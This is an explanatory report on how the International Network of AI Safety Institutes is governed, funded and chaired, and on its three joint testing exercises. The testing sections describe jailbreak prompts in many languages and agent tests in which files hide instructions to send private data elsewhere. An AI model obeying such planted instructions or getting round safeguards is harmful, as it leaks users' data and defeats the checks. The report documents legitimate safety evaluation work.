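# How the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is chaired, run and paid for

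## What the Network is, and the structures proposed for it in 2024

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union that test and study advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments said they wanted such a network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The members first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the United Kingdom became its Network Coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

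The Network began without a staff, a budget or written rules of procedure. In the weeks before the San Francisco meeting, researchers at three think tanks published ideas about how to organise it. They disagreed mostly about who should make its decisions, organise its work and pay for it.

### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests and studies advanced AI. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, at the time of an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Japan's followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three have technical experts working inside government, a remit that covers only the safety of advanced systems, and no power to regulate.

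The institutes' main activity is evaluation, which means giving a model a range of tasks to learn what it can do and how it behaves. The UK AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) checked, for example, whether models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology. It also checked whether models could take long sequences of actions that people would struggle to control, and whether users could get round the safeguards. An institute without regulatory powers needs a company's agreement to evaluate a model before its release. Araujo and colleagues thought that being inside government probably helped institutes get that agreement, since a company that refused might face tougher enforcement later.

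Not every member of the Network fits this description. The EU takes part through its AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI Act. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, argued in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024) that the Office was not really a safety institute, and that a new body might do the safety work better. Japan's institute had ruled out research and development of its own and planned to draw on other institutes' evaluations. Kenya and Australia had yet to state whether they would create an institute at all, as Allen and Adamson noted in CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a think tank in Washington.)

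The members' budgets differed just as much. The UK institute started with £100 million, and Allen and Adamson's sources put its budget at roughly £50 million a year. The US AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, had $10 million for 2024/25, and CFG pointed out that its funding depended on Congress each year.

### From the Seoul statement to ten members

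On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In the last paragraph, the signatories expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The statement also lists steps that cooperation "may include", such as exchanging evaluations and data sets, monitoring harms and safety incidents, and sharing information about models "as appropriate".

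The UK government's press release of the same day, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), described a firmer commitment than the leaders had made. It said cooperation "will include" sharing information about models and their risks.

By September the list of participants had changed. Allen and Adamson wrote that Kenya took the last place among the initial members at this point. Germany and Italy, which had both signed at Seoul, did not get their own seats and take part only through the EU. France has its own seat as well as a share in the EU's. Also in September, Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, and Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, announced that their departments would host the first convening, as meetings of the Network's members are usually called. Convenings tend to take place beside a summit or a research conference.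 The announcement, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce...* (2024), was published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses the US institute. It invited experts from each member's institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office", which covered members that had no institute.

That left ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK institute listed the same ten in July 2026 in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

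### The mission statement

The members launched the Network with a one-page mission statement, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued on 21 November, the second day of the San Francisco convening. In it they described the Network as a "forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world" and set out four areas of joint work:

- Research: they plan to advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and to share the most relevant results "as appropriate".
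- Testing: they plan to work towards common best practices, which "may include" joint testing exercises and the sharing of results from domestic evaluations, "as appropriate".
- Guidance: they plan to encourage shared approaches, for instance to interpreting tests, "where appropriate".
- Inclusion: they plan to engage countries at every level of development by sharing information and technical tools, "where appropriate".

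In the research clause, the qualifier applies to sharing results, not to the plan to do research. Joint tests have two qualifiers, "may include" and "as appropriate". The statement does not define what is appropriate, so each member can judge for itself, and a member that shared none of its results would not breach the text. The members also tied the whole programme to their existing mandates. Such caution is practical, because an office that enforces a law on AI companies and an institute that relies on those companies' goodwill could hardly promise to share the same things.

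The mission statement has no clause on voting, admitting new members, money or staff, and it doesn't mention a chair. In a fact sheet released a day earlier, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch...* (2024), the US government, which hosted the convening, described its own institute as the Network's "inaugural Chair" and announced that members would discuss "governance, structure, and meeting cadence" there. "Inaugural" implies that other chairs would follow, but the fact sheet doesn't give a term of office, a method for choosing a successor or a list of the chair's powers.

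### How the group worked before it first met

Between May and November 2024 the Network's members had not chosen how to run it, and the Seoul statement did not specify this. Allen and Adamson found no leader and no voting rules, so members had equal responsibilities and either acted by consensus or opted in to projects individually. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, likewise found no formal procedure for judging eligibility or making decisions. They thought the Network was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single body.

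The Network had no secretariat, the standing staff that in most international groupings arranges meetings, keeps records and carries work forward between meetings. According to Adan and colleagues, the UK and US institutes instead arranged meetings, circulated information and passed on advice about running an institute. The US Departments of State and Commerce helped with the San Francisco meeting, and the UK institute, the best funded, played a central supporting role across projects. Each government paid for its own people's work.

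The technical work followed a similar pattern, with lead institutes designing and running joint projects for the other members. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the Network's first joint testing exercise, in which several members tested the same AI models and compared methods and results. NIST reported that they had finished it by the time of the convening. In the third exercise, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

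This informal arrangement spared members from negotiating a common budget and let a willing institute start a project without waiting for the others. But the Network's continuity depended on two governments that had no obligation to keep volunteering. Adan and colleagues also thought that having to keep meetings and joint projects going informally strained individual institutes.

### Three sets of proposals

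Adan and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed giving the Network more structure, starting with its membership. Core members, meaning countries with an established institute or equivalent body, would vote, lead working groups and have access to everything the Network shared. Associate members, whose governments were only starting to work on AI safety, would join working groups and see some of the shared material but would not vote. Other governments, international organisations, universities and AI companies could join particular projects as observers.

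The tiers were proposed because a wider membership brings legitimacy, and perhaps money, but makes sensitive technical work harder, especially if some newcomers have weak cybersecurity or if existing members see them as rivals. China was the hard case. Under the proposal, it might be an associate, or particular Chinese researchers and institutions might be observers, so that members would not have to choose between fully including China and excluding it. AI companies were also difficult to place, because they hold much of the expertise but might capture the group. The proposal would have limited them to observer status and to certain working groups.

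Applied strictly, these criteria would have taken votes away from two of the ten founding members, Australia and Kenya, the only African member. Both were already equal members of the Network, but neither had an established institute in the autumn of 2024. They would have kept their votes only if some other office counted as an equivalent body.

The same authors proposed a small secretariat that would help members cooperate but have no independent power. Countries with the most developed institutes, probably the UK and the US, would fill its permanent positions, and perhaps one to three other core members would rotate through the rest. Working groups, some standing and some tied to one project, would bring together the members with the skill and interest for a given task. The authors feared that without these groups, ten or more members would settle for the least that all could accept. A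 joint fund would pay for the secretariat and help poorer members take part. Contributions might be voluntary at first and later follow a formula based on, for example, the size of each economy.

Allen and Adamson focused more on incentives. They thought members' influence should in the long run be proportionate to the time, money, expertise and other resources they contribute, which would give them a reason to invest. They argued that consensus builds goodwill but makes it hard to act, that a single leader can look unfair, and that a rotating leader can be ineffectual and serve the interests of whichever country holds the post. The more mature institutes, such as those of the US, the UK and Singapore, would do more of the work for the time being, and others would contribute in more specialised ways.

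They also wanted the US to lead, partly because the Network's safety practices would mostly affect American companies. (Microsoft funded their report.) But they insisted that the US earn the position by committing resources. That was a demanding condition, given the budgets they cited. The UK institute had several times the money of the American one. The American institute's hopes for more rested on a pending request to Congress for a $47.7 million increase, which was also meant to cover wider work on AI research, standards and testing. CFG expected the UK institute to remain the leader, and thought the American one might end up with a smaller international role if its funding or political support failed.

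In *Safer together* (2024), the AI governance non-profit The Future Society focused on where a secretariat should sit. It compared a secretariat that rotates among members, as in the G7, with one that stays in a single country and one hosted by an intergovernmental organisation such as the OECD or the UN. It gave the secretariat a larger role than Adan and colleagues did. As well as organising meetings, the secretariat would manage admissions, draft terms of reference, raise money and represent the Network abroad.

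### Continuity, neutrality, speed and cost

The table compares the designs. For the three possible homes of a secretariat, most entries on continuity, neutrality and speed come from The Future Society's comparison. The rest are inferences from the proposals and from how members paid for the work in 2024.

| Design | Continuity | Neutrality | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating secretariat | Weak, because know-how is lost at each handover | Good over time, though each host can push its own agenda | Slower on long projects | Falls on each host in turn |
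| Secretariat fixed in one country | Strong while the host stays committed | Weak, because others may suspect bias | Good, with offices and contacts in place | Falls mainly on the host |
| Secretariat in the OECD or UN | Strong | Strong | Slow procedures and slow dealings with AI companies | Shared among members, perhaps by size of economy |
| Permanent and rotating seats (Adan and colleagues) | Fairly strong, through the permanent seats | Partial, since the same few countries always have a seat | Fairly good, with a small staff and working groups | A joint fund, voluntary at first |
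| Influence by contribution (Allen and Adamson) | Depends on the largest contributors' budgets | Weak by design | Probably faster than consensus | Falls mostly on those who lead |

The one-country model offers less continuity than it seems to. A fixed office keeps its files and staff only as long as the host government is willing to pay for them, and a secretariat in Washington in 2024 would have depended on an annual vote in Congress in a presidential election year. *Safer together* warns that political shifts could lead institutes to stop collaborating, and that relying heavily on a partner could therefore be harmful. Two permanent seats in two countries would spread that risk, and an international organisation would spread it further.

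A biased secretariat would be a more serious problem if the Network were a regulator. Because members choose which projects to join and what to share, a member that dislikes the agenda can stay out. Bias could still matter indirectly, because Allen and Adamson expected that the EU AI Office might draw on the Network's work when writing codes of practice for the companies it regulates. They saw this as a reason for the US to lead, whereas a European official could see it as a reason for someone else to lead. Moving the secretariat to the UN or OECD would ease that suspicion, but The Future Society thought that the need to balance many national interests could draw attention away from the risks of the most advanced systems.

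The informal arrangement worked faster than its critics' proposals might suggest. Three institutes led a first joint test to completion within six months of the Seoul summit, with no secretariat or voting rules. A pilot is easier than a long programme, and both organising governments were enthusiastic at the time. Still, the test suggests that the need for everyone to agree slows a group like this, and that project-based working groups would have kept most of the benefit of opting in.

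The proposals give the least detail on cost. Adan and colleagues listed possible sources of money, including companies and philanthropies if there were stronger rules on transparency, but neither they nor Allen and Adamson estimated what a secretariat would cost. A joint fund would not have immediately ended the dependence on a few rich members, because while contributions remained voluntary, most of the money would probably have come from the governments already paying for the work.

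## The American chair and the money behind the Network, November 2024 to November 2025

The US Departments of Commerce and State co-hosted the Network's first convening in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. NIST described it as a technical working meeting on three topics: the risks of synthetic content (AI-generated text, images, audio and video), the testing of foundation models (general-purpose models on which companies build products), and risk assessments for advanced systems. AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from governments outside the Network joined the members' experts. The members had already agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, but they still had to work out how an institute would meet those criteria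 in practice.

The members also had to decide how to run the Network and what its American chair would do. They do not appear to have published what they decided in San Francisco, or any later document that sets the chair's term or powers. A chair can presumably call meetings and suggest an agenda. But each member chose what to share, so the US had no evident way to make another government join a project or hand over a result.

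The only hint that the chair had a set term comes from an interview eight months later. In *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025), the head of the South Korean institute said the UK would take over leadership from the US after November 2025. That was a year after the launch, so the chair may have been a one-year post from the start, but the members could equally have settled the date during 2025.

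### The $11 million for research on synthetic content

Before the convening, the US government announced "more than $11 million" for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as fraud, impersonation and sexual images of children. Three governments and three private funders made the pledges in response to a joint research agenda that the members had outlined. The table lists the amounts NIST published, in millions of US dollars.

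| Funder | Pledge | Counting one year | Counting all four Korean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Agency for International Development (USAID) | 3.8 for one fiscal year | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| Australia, through its national science agency | 1.42 a year | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| South Korea | 1.8 a year for four years | 1.80 | 7.20 |
| Knight Foundation | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| AI Safety Fund | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Omidyar Network | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
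| Total | | 11.27 | 16.67 |

The one-year total of $11.27 million matches the headline figure. Governments account for $7.02 million, more than half of it from the United States. Leading AI developers set up the AI Safety Fund, a non-profit, with philanthropies, so part of the private money came from the industry whose models the institutes test.

Each funder kept control of its own money and chose its own projects, and the Network had no common account. South Korea planned to spend its share through its own institute's research programme, and the Knight Foundation would support scholarship that fitted the agenda. USAID's pledge was the least closely tied to the agenda. The agency meant it for building skills, research and the use of safe AI in the countries where it worked, and research on synthetic content was only one of the things it would support. No funder pledged anything towards the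 joint fund that Adan and colleagues had proposed.

USAID's pledge was also the most at risk of the six. It covered only the fiscal year ending in September 2025, and the Trump administration dismantled the agency before then. If none of the $3.8 million reached researchers, the one-year total would fall to $7.47 million and the government share to $3.22 million, which is less than the private funders had promised.

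Work on the research agenda continued. Australia and Canada co-led the version that the Network published in July 2025, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The pledges were fairly well protected against a loss of American interest because the money did not go through the chair.

### The US institute under a new administration

Observers doubted the American chair before the first convening had finished. Congress had never passed a law establishing the US institute, which was created under a 2023 executive order by Joe Biden that Trump had promised to repeal. On the opening day SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, warned that the institute's uncertain future could make it hard to sustain leadership in AI safety. A commentary in Tech Policy Press went further and suggested that preserving American membership of the Network,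 as well as American leadership, would take skill.

Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and soon revoked the order. In early February the US institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left. Under her, the institute had agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, and had worked with safety bodies abroad. *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (Insurance Journal, 2025) quoted Kelly as confident that the institute's future was "bright", but said the new administration's plans for it were unclear. Two weeks later NIST, the institute's parent agency, seemed to be in danger too. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described the reaction to reports that the administration was targeting NIST.

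The tone from Washington had changed too. In San Francisco, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, had argued that safety breeds trust and that trust speeds up adoption, as TIME magazine reported. Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". In March, NIST instructed scientists who worked with it to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*

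In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute's mission had been to help define and advance the science of AI safety. The German Marshall Fund summarized the new mission as evaluating and enhancing American innovation in AI. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the institute to develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry write voluntary standards.

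Much of the Network's work could fit inside that remit, since an institute needs reliable tests whether it measures the security of AI systems or studies their safety. The administration kept the US in the Network. NIST later explained that the US institute took part to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The Biden administration had also given commercial reasons for the Network in 2024, when it hoped to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". The US government therefore remained interested in common testing methods after it dropped the language of safety, perhaps because most of the companies that would face incompatible tests are American.

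### How the renaming affected the chair

The US remained chair after its institute dropped "safety" from its name in June. In late July Yoo still said the UK was due to take over, and did not suggest that the institute's new name or mission had changed the plan.

When the members met in Canada in July 2025, they also discussed changing the Network's name. Some objected, and the Network kept its old name until December. Whoever proposed the change, the outgoing and incoming leaders had both already renamed their own institutes. This is the clearest sign from 2025 of how little the chair could decide alone, since it could not, or at least did not, override a few reluctant members even on a change that cost nothing and committed nobody to any work.

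Working by consent also protected the Network from its chair. A chair with real authority over the agenda might have steered joint projects away from subjects its government disliked. Instead, a change of policy in Washington altered what one member wanted and left the others free to carry on. According to the South Korean institute's head, members agreed at the meeting that growing differences between their countries' approaches should not deter them from working together.

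### What the chair is known to have done in 2025

The meeting took place in Vancouver, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed representatives of nine members, including the US; only Kenya was missing. Besides the research agenda that Australia and Canada led, the Network published the results of its latest joint testing exercise, which Singapore and the UK led. The department's account does not mention a chair or credit the US with leading any of this work.

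The news item is short, and what it leaves out is weak evidence, because press notices seldom mention arranging calls, circulating drafts or settling an agenda. The American and British institutes had done a good deal of that work in 2024. The change in the visible work is clearer. American experts had helped lead the first joint test in 2024, while four other members led the work that the Network published in Vancouver. The US institute did host the next meeting, in San Diego in December 2025, where the UK took over.

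Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) had predicted a vacuum in global AI safety leadership as the US gave up on technology cooperation and "potentially" powered down its institute, and urged the UK and EU to fill it. The German Marshall Fund, looking back on the first year of Trump's second term, disagreed with what it saw as a European belief that the US had fully retreated from AI safety. Its evidence included continued US membership of the Network.

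The events of 2025 did not fully support either view. The US institute survived, sent people to Vancouver and hosted the San Diego meeting, so the vacuum Chatham House feared did not open. But its continued membership is weak evidence of commitment, because a government could stay in the Network, and even chair it, while doing hardly any of its joint research. NIST later described the US institute as the Network's founder without mentioning its year as chair.

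### What members could afford

The Network's joint work depended much more on members' own budgets than on the synthetic-content pledges. In autumn 2024 CSIS found that most members had annual budgets of around $10 million, less than a sixth of the UK institute's. Canada had pledged C$50 million (about US$36 million) for an institute over an unspecified period. The more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff each, mostly technical experts, and the EU AI Office's safety unit was likely to have about 50. The US therefore took the chair with roughly the same budget as most other members. At the same convening, its institute also took charge of a new task force to coordinate national security testing across several US departments and agencies.

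CSIS had advised the US to earn its leadership by committing resources, but Congress did not provide them. The US institute received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. (CAISI is the renamed institute, and OSTP is the White House science office.) Members of Congress who wanted more money for NIST pointed out in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that this came out of $55 million for all of the agency's AI research and measurement. The funding stayed level through a change of president, a new name and a new mission, so hostility to AI safety cannot be the whole reason it was small.

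By 2026 both parties wanted to increase the institute's funding. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise it from $11.0 million, slightly above FedScoop's starting figure, to $28.0 million in fiscal year 2027. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The extra money was for speeding up innovation, spreading American AI abroad, testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and analysing advanced Chinese models. The plans included no item for the Network.

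A bill to give the institute a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year. At a July 2026 hearing, its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said the institute needed closer to $100 million. However, he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet know the right figure. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the hearing that the institute struggled to recruit people who could easily earn more in private companies.

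The British institute still had a much larger budget than the American one. The UK government's spending review of June 2025 gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. If that sum covers four years, it comes to £60 million (about $80 million) a year, which would be consistent with ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November 2026 that put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. In October 2026 the UK promised another £120 million, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not say over what period.

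Staffing had also diverged. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, said in its 2025–26 annual report that the British institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models. In July 2026 the government said it would move the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. The October announcement suggests that the move did not put the institute's funding at risk.

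The US institute had three heads in 2026, after the US had given up the Network's chair. The administration pushed out Collin Burns after four days over his ties to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over in late April and resigned after about three months. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* reported that Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only weeks earlier, would run the institute temporarily. He was still doing both jobs in November, when ABC News reported that the institute had lost staff, stopped publishing its research and changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

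Money helps to explain why the UK was a natural successor, but members did not need a large budget to lead a project. Australia, which had no established institute in autumn 2024, was co-leading the research agenda on synthetic content within a year. Differences in members' budgets matter more when several countries run the same tests on the same models, because that takes computing power, engineers and access to the models, while writing an agenda mainly takes experts' time.

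## Joint tests run by lead institutes, and what members share

The Network's members have published three joint testing exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. In each, the lead institutes ran most of the models, while other members contributed languages, tasks and checks. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) recorded every member's role and found no later exercise that the Network had published by October 2026.

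### The 2024 pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024 on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They used three public benchmarks, or fixed sets of questions for comparing models. GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 contains questions about short passages, including some that the passages don't answer, so a model that answers those is making something up. MMMLU compares a model's performance in 14 languages.

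Members knew that models already scored close to the maximum on the first two benchmarks, but they wanted to find out whether three teams would get the same result from the same model. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024) reports initial GSM8K scores of 89.9% from the Singaporean team, 94.8% from the British team and 96.4% from the American team, although all three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together and found that they had set different limits on answer length and that their software picked out the final answer in different ways. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

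The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0. The American team spent longer on its instructions and had the model reason before answering. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. The gap of more than nine points between the American and British scores came largely from how much effort each team put into getting a good performance, so a government that saw only the British score would have thought the model noticeably weaker.

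Only the US institute ran MMMLU. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but all the worked examples were in English. Members discussing the results thought native speakers could help make such tests more balanced. That gave members with few engineers a way to contribute.

### One question in the multilingual exercise

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, according to the Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Its main part tested whether the safeguards of two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, worked equally well in ten languages. The full report on that part, Vij, Chua and colleagues' *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), is detailed enough to follow one question through the process. In that question, a user has a lock of hair from a named man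 at a given address and asks whether they can DNA-test it.

The Singaporean institute assembled 699 English prompts from three public data sets, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The hair question came from a Japanese data set, judging by the name and address. A model's answer passes only if it does not "endorse, enable or encourage" the disclosure of private information.

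Members then translated the prompts into nine other languages. Canada, which handled Cantonese and Farsi, translated the whole Japanese data set into Cantonese with Microsoft's translation software. A native speaker had to correct the output heavily because the software kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin.

Singapore ran the prompts on both models in all ten languages, using its own testing software, Moonshot. Japan repeated the Japanese tests on its own systems, and Australia did the same for Mandarin, to see whether a different computing environment changed the results. A third AI model then graded the answers. It passed the answer to the hair question, which was factual and included a warning, but a human reviewer failed that answer because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

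The human verdict took precedence, so the answer lowered the model's rate of acceptable answers and the disagreement counted against the AI judge. Singapore combined the figures from all the languages, and the members responsible for each language wrote up their observations.

| Stage | Staff | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing prompts and criteria | Singapore, after discussion with other members | Singapore, for trial runs |
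| Translating | Members with speakers of each language | Ordinary translation software |
| Running the models | Singapore; Japan and Australia for one language each | Singapore for all ten languages; Japan and Australia for their repeat runs |
| Checking answers | Each participating institute, for one to three languages | Very little |
| Combining results | Singapore, with chapters from other members | Very little |

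On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. The lessons about method remain more useful than the scores, because newer models have long since replaced both of those tested and most of the figures come from a single run. For example, Canada's reviewers found something a single central team could easily have missed: a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer tested for misuse under Canadian law, because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired there in 2016.

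The UK led a smaller part on cybersecurity. It ran Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean, and on 13,000 prompts from an unpublished French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. This time the members agreed on prompts and on one software package, the UK institute's Inspect, before they started. They found that this saved time compared with the pilot. They had learned from the pilot without a secretariat, perhaps because two of its three leads were still in charge.

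### Testing agents in 2025

The third exercise dealt with agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools such as email to carry out a task. Every member except the US took part, though the participants still used the US institute's version of one benchmark.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both halves of the work. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, a harmless request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send private data elsewhere. France contributed tasks from an existing benchmark, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Translation was harder than before because members had to decide which parts of the simulated tools' code to translate and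 then keep the tools consistent with the tasks. France and South Korea also ran their own variations with other models and settings.

The larger agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23%. One AI judge disagreed with human reviewers in roughly 23% of cases and another in roughly 28%, according to the UK institute's *International joint testing exercise*. With 156 tasks and a single run, chance alone could move a 40% pass rate up or down by about eight points, so small differences between languages are weak evidence of a real difference.

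Canada's reviewers noticed that the agents were sometimes harder to hijack when an attacker planted instructions in Farsi rather than English, a difference that was not visible in the averages. They thought the agents were too weak in Farsi to carry out the instructions, and expected them to become less safe as they improved. Agents have improved a great deal since, but the Network has not published a repeat of the test.

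In the half that the UK led, the British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office ran two models on 119 hacking puzzles, changing one setting at a time. Doubling the limit on the text a model could process and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), led to almost no extra successes. Faults in the test environment were a bigger problem, and a keyword search found signs of them in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong file name.

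Members from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. Seah and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of which model did worse when its answers were more random, and the UK institute's summary repeats one of them. The contradiction may be a result of splitting up the work, and a central editor might have caught it.

Members could take part without a large permanent staff. In *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists experts from the national science agency's data research arm, a university, the Gradient Institute and two other outside organisations.

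### Who ran the models

Singapore and the UK helped lead all three exercises and ran models in each. Australia ran tests in the last two, while France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so only in the third. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. Kenya went from checking answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks, but Singapore still ran those tasks and set the scoring method. Adan and colleagues argue that a member in this position takes part without gaining the ability to test AI independently, and they recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

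Canada and Kenya may have lacked computing power or engineers, or may simply have agreed to specialise in languages. Published documents cannot settle this. Neither poverty nor secrecy can be the whole explanation, since Canada is a rich country and anyone could download most of the models. Running everything in one place also helps avoid differences in results that have nothing to do with the model, which the pilot had shown separate teams easily produce.

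A lead institute cannot easily check a scoring system in languages its staff do not speak. In the agent exercise, the AI judges were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Most Telugu and Hindi speakers live in India, which is not a member of the network.

### What is easy to share

During these exercises members exchanged code, prompts, translations and logs. None of the published reports describes a test of an unreleased model. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, explains why it might be harder to go further. The paper asks whether a piece of information is commercially sensitive, and whether a leak could help someone build more powerful AI or threaten national security. The answers produce three groups:

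- Safe to share by default: testing standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, and advice on running an institute.
- To decide case by case: early research, forecasts, detailed test methods, and test results once a model is on the market.
- Not for the whole Network by default: access to unreleased models, test results from before release, companies' trade secrets, and detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies.

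Detailed methods are in the middle group because a good test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack may also show an attacker how to get that help. The mission statement's phrase "as appropriate" lets each member decide what belongs in each group.

Pairs of governments can cooperate more closely than the Network as a whole. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported that the UK and US had an agreement in 2024 to share information and develop tests together. Their institutes also tested an Anthropic model together that autumn, according to *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024). Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources announced a memorandum between Australia and Canada on exchanging information about AI risks, methods and evaluations.

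### Access to unreleased models

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute relies on companies' goodwill for access to models. It could lose that goodwill by passing a company's secrets to nine other members. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely, and members' cybersecurity varies. When a test concerns cyberattacks or biological weapons, a government may not want to share the results even if the company agrees.

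A company might also hesitate to let other institutes share its test results with the EU's AI Office, because the Office is a regulator and could later investigate the company. But the Office may not need the other institutes' help to learn about new models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in 2026 that OpenAI had given the European Commission access to a new model. A Commission spokesperson said the Office's enforcement powers, which were due to start in August, would secure access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos too if necessary.

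Companies have therefore dealt with each government separately, and access has been uneven. By April 2026 the British institute had tested Anthropic's Mythos, while Germany's cybersecurity agency had held talks with the company but had no direct access, according to The Decoder, an AI news site.

British access soon looked less secure. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* described a newer version apparently released without British testing. That month, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the US government wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them. By 11 October, the Trump administration had dropped its request that companies withhold such models from the institute, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on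 Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph.

By then the UK was the Network's coordinator, and one member had asked companies to withhold their models from it. The Network's rules could not have prevented this, and better organisation would probably not have helped, because the companies and the US government controlled access and the other members had no say over them.

### The case for a common secure channel

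In their 2024 paper on the Network, Adan and colleagues proposed a formal, secure way to exchange technical details. They compared it to how the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that fights money laundering, helps national financial intelligence units exchange information. Institutes could then avoid repeating each other's tests, and those without access to a model could still learn about its risks. A common system could also have minimum security standards, unlike scattered emails and calls.

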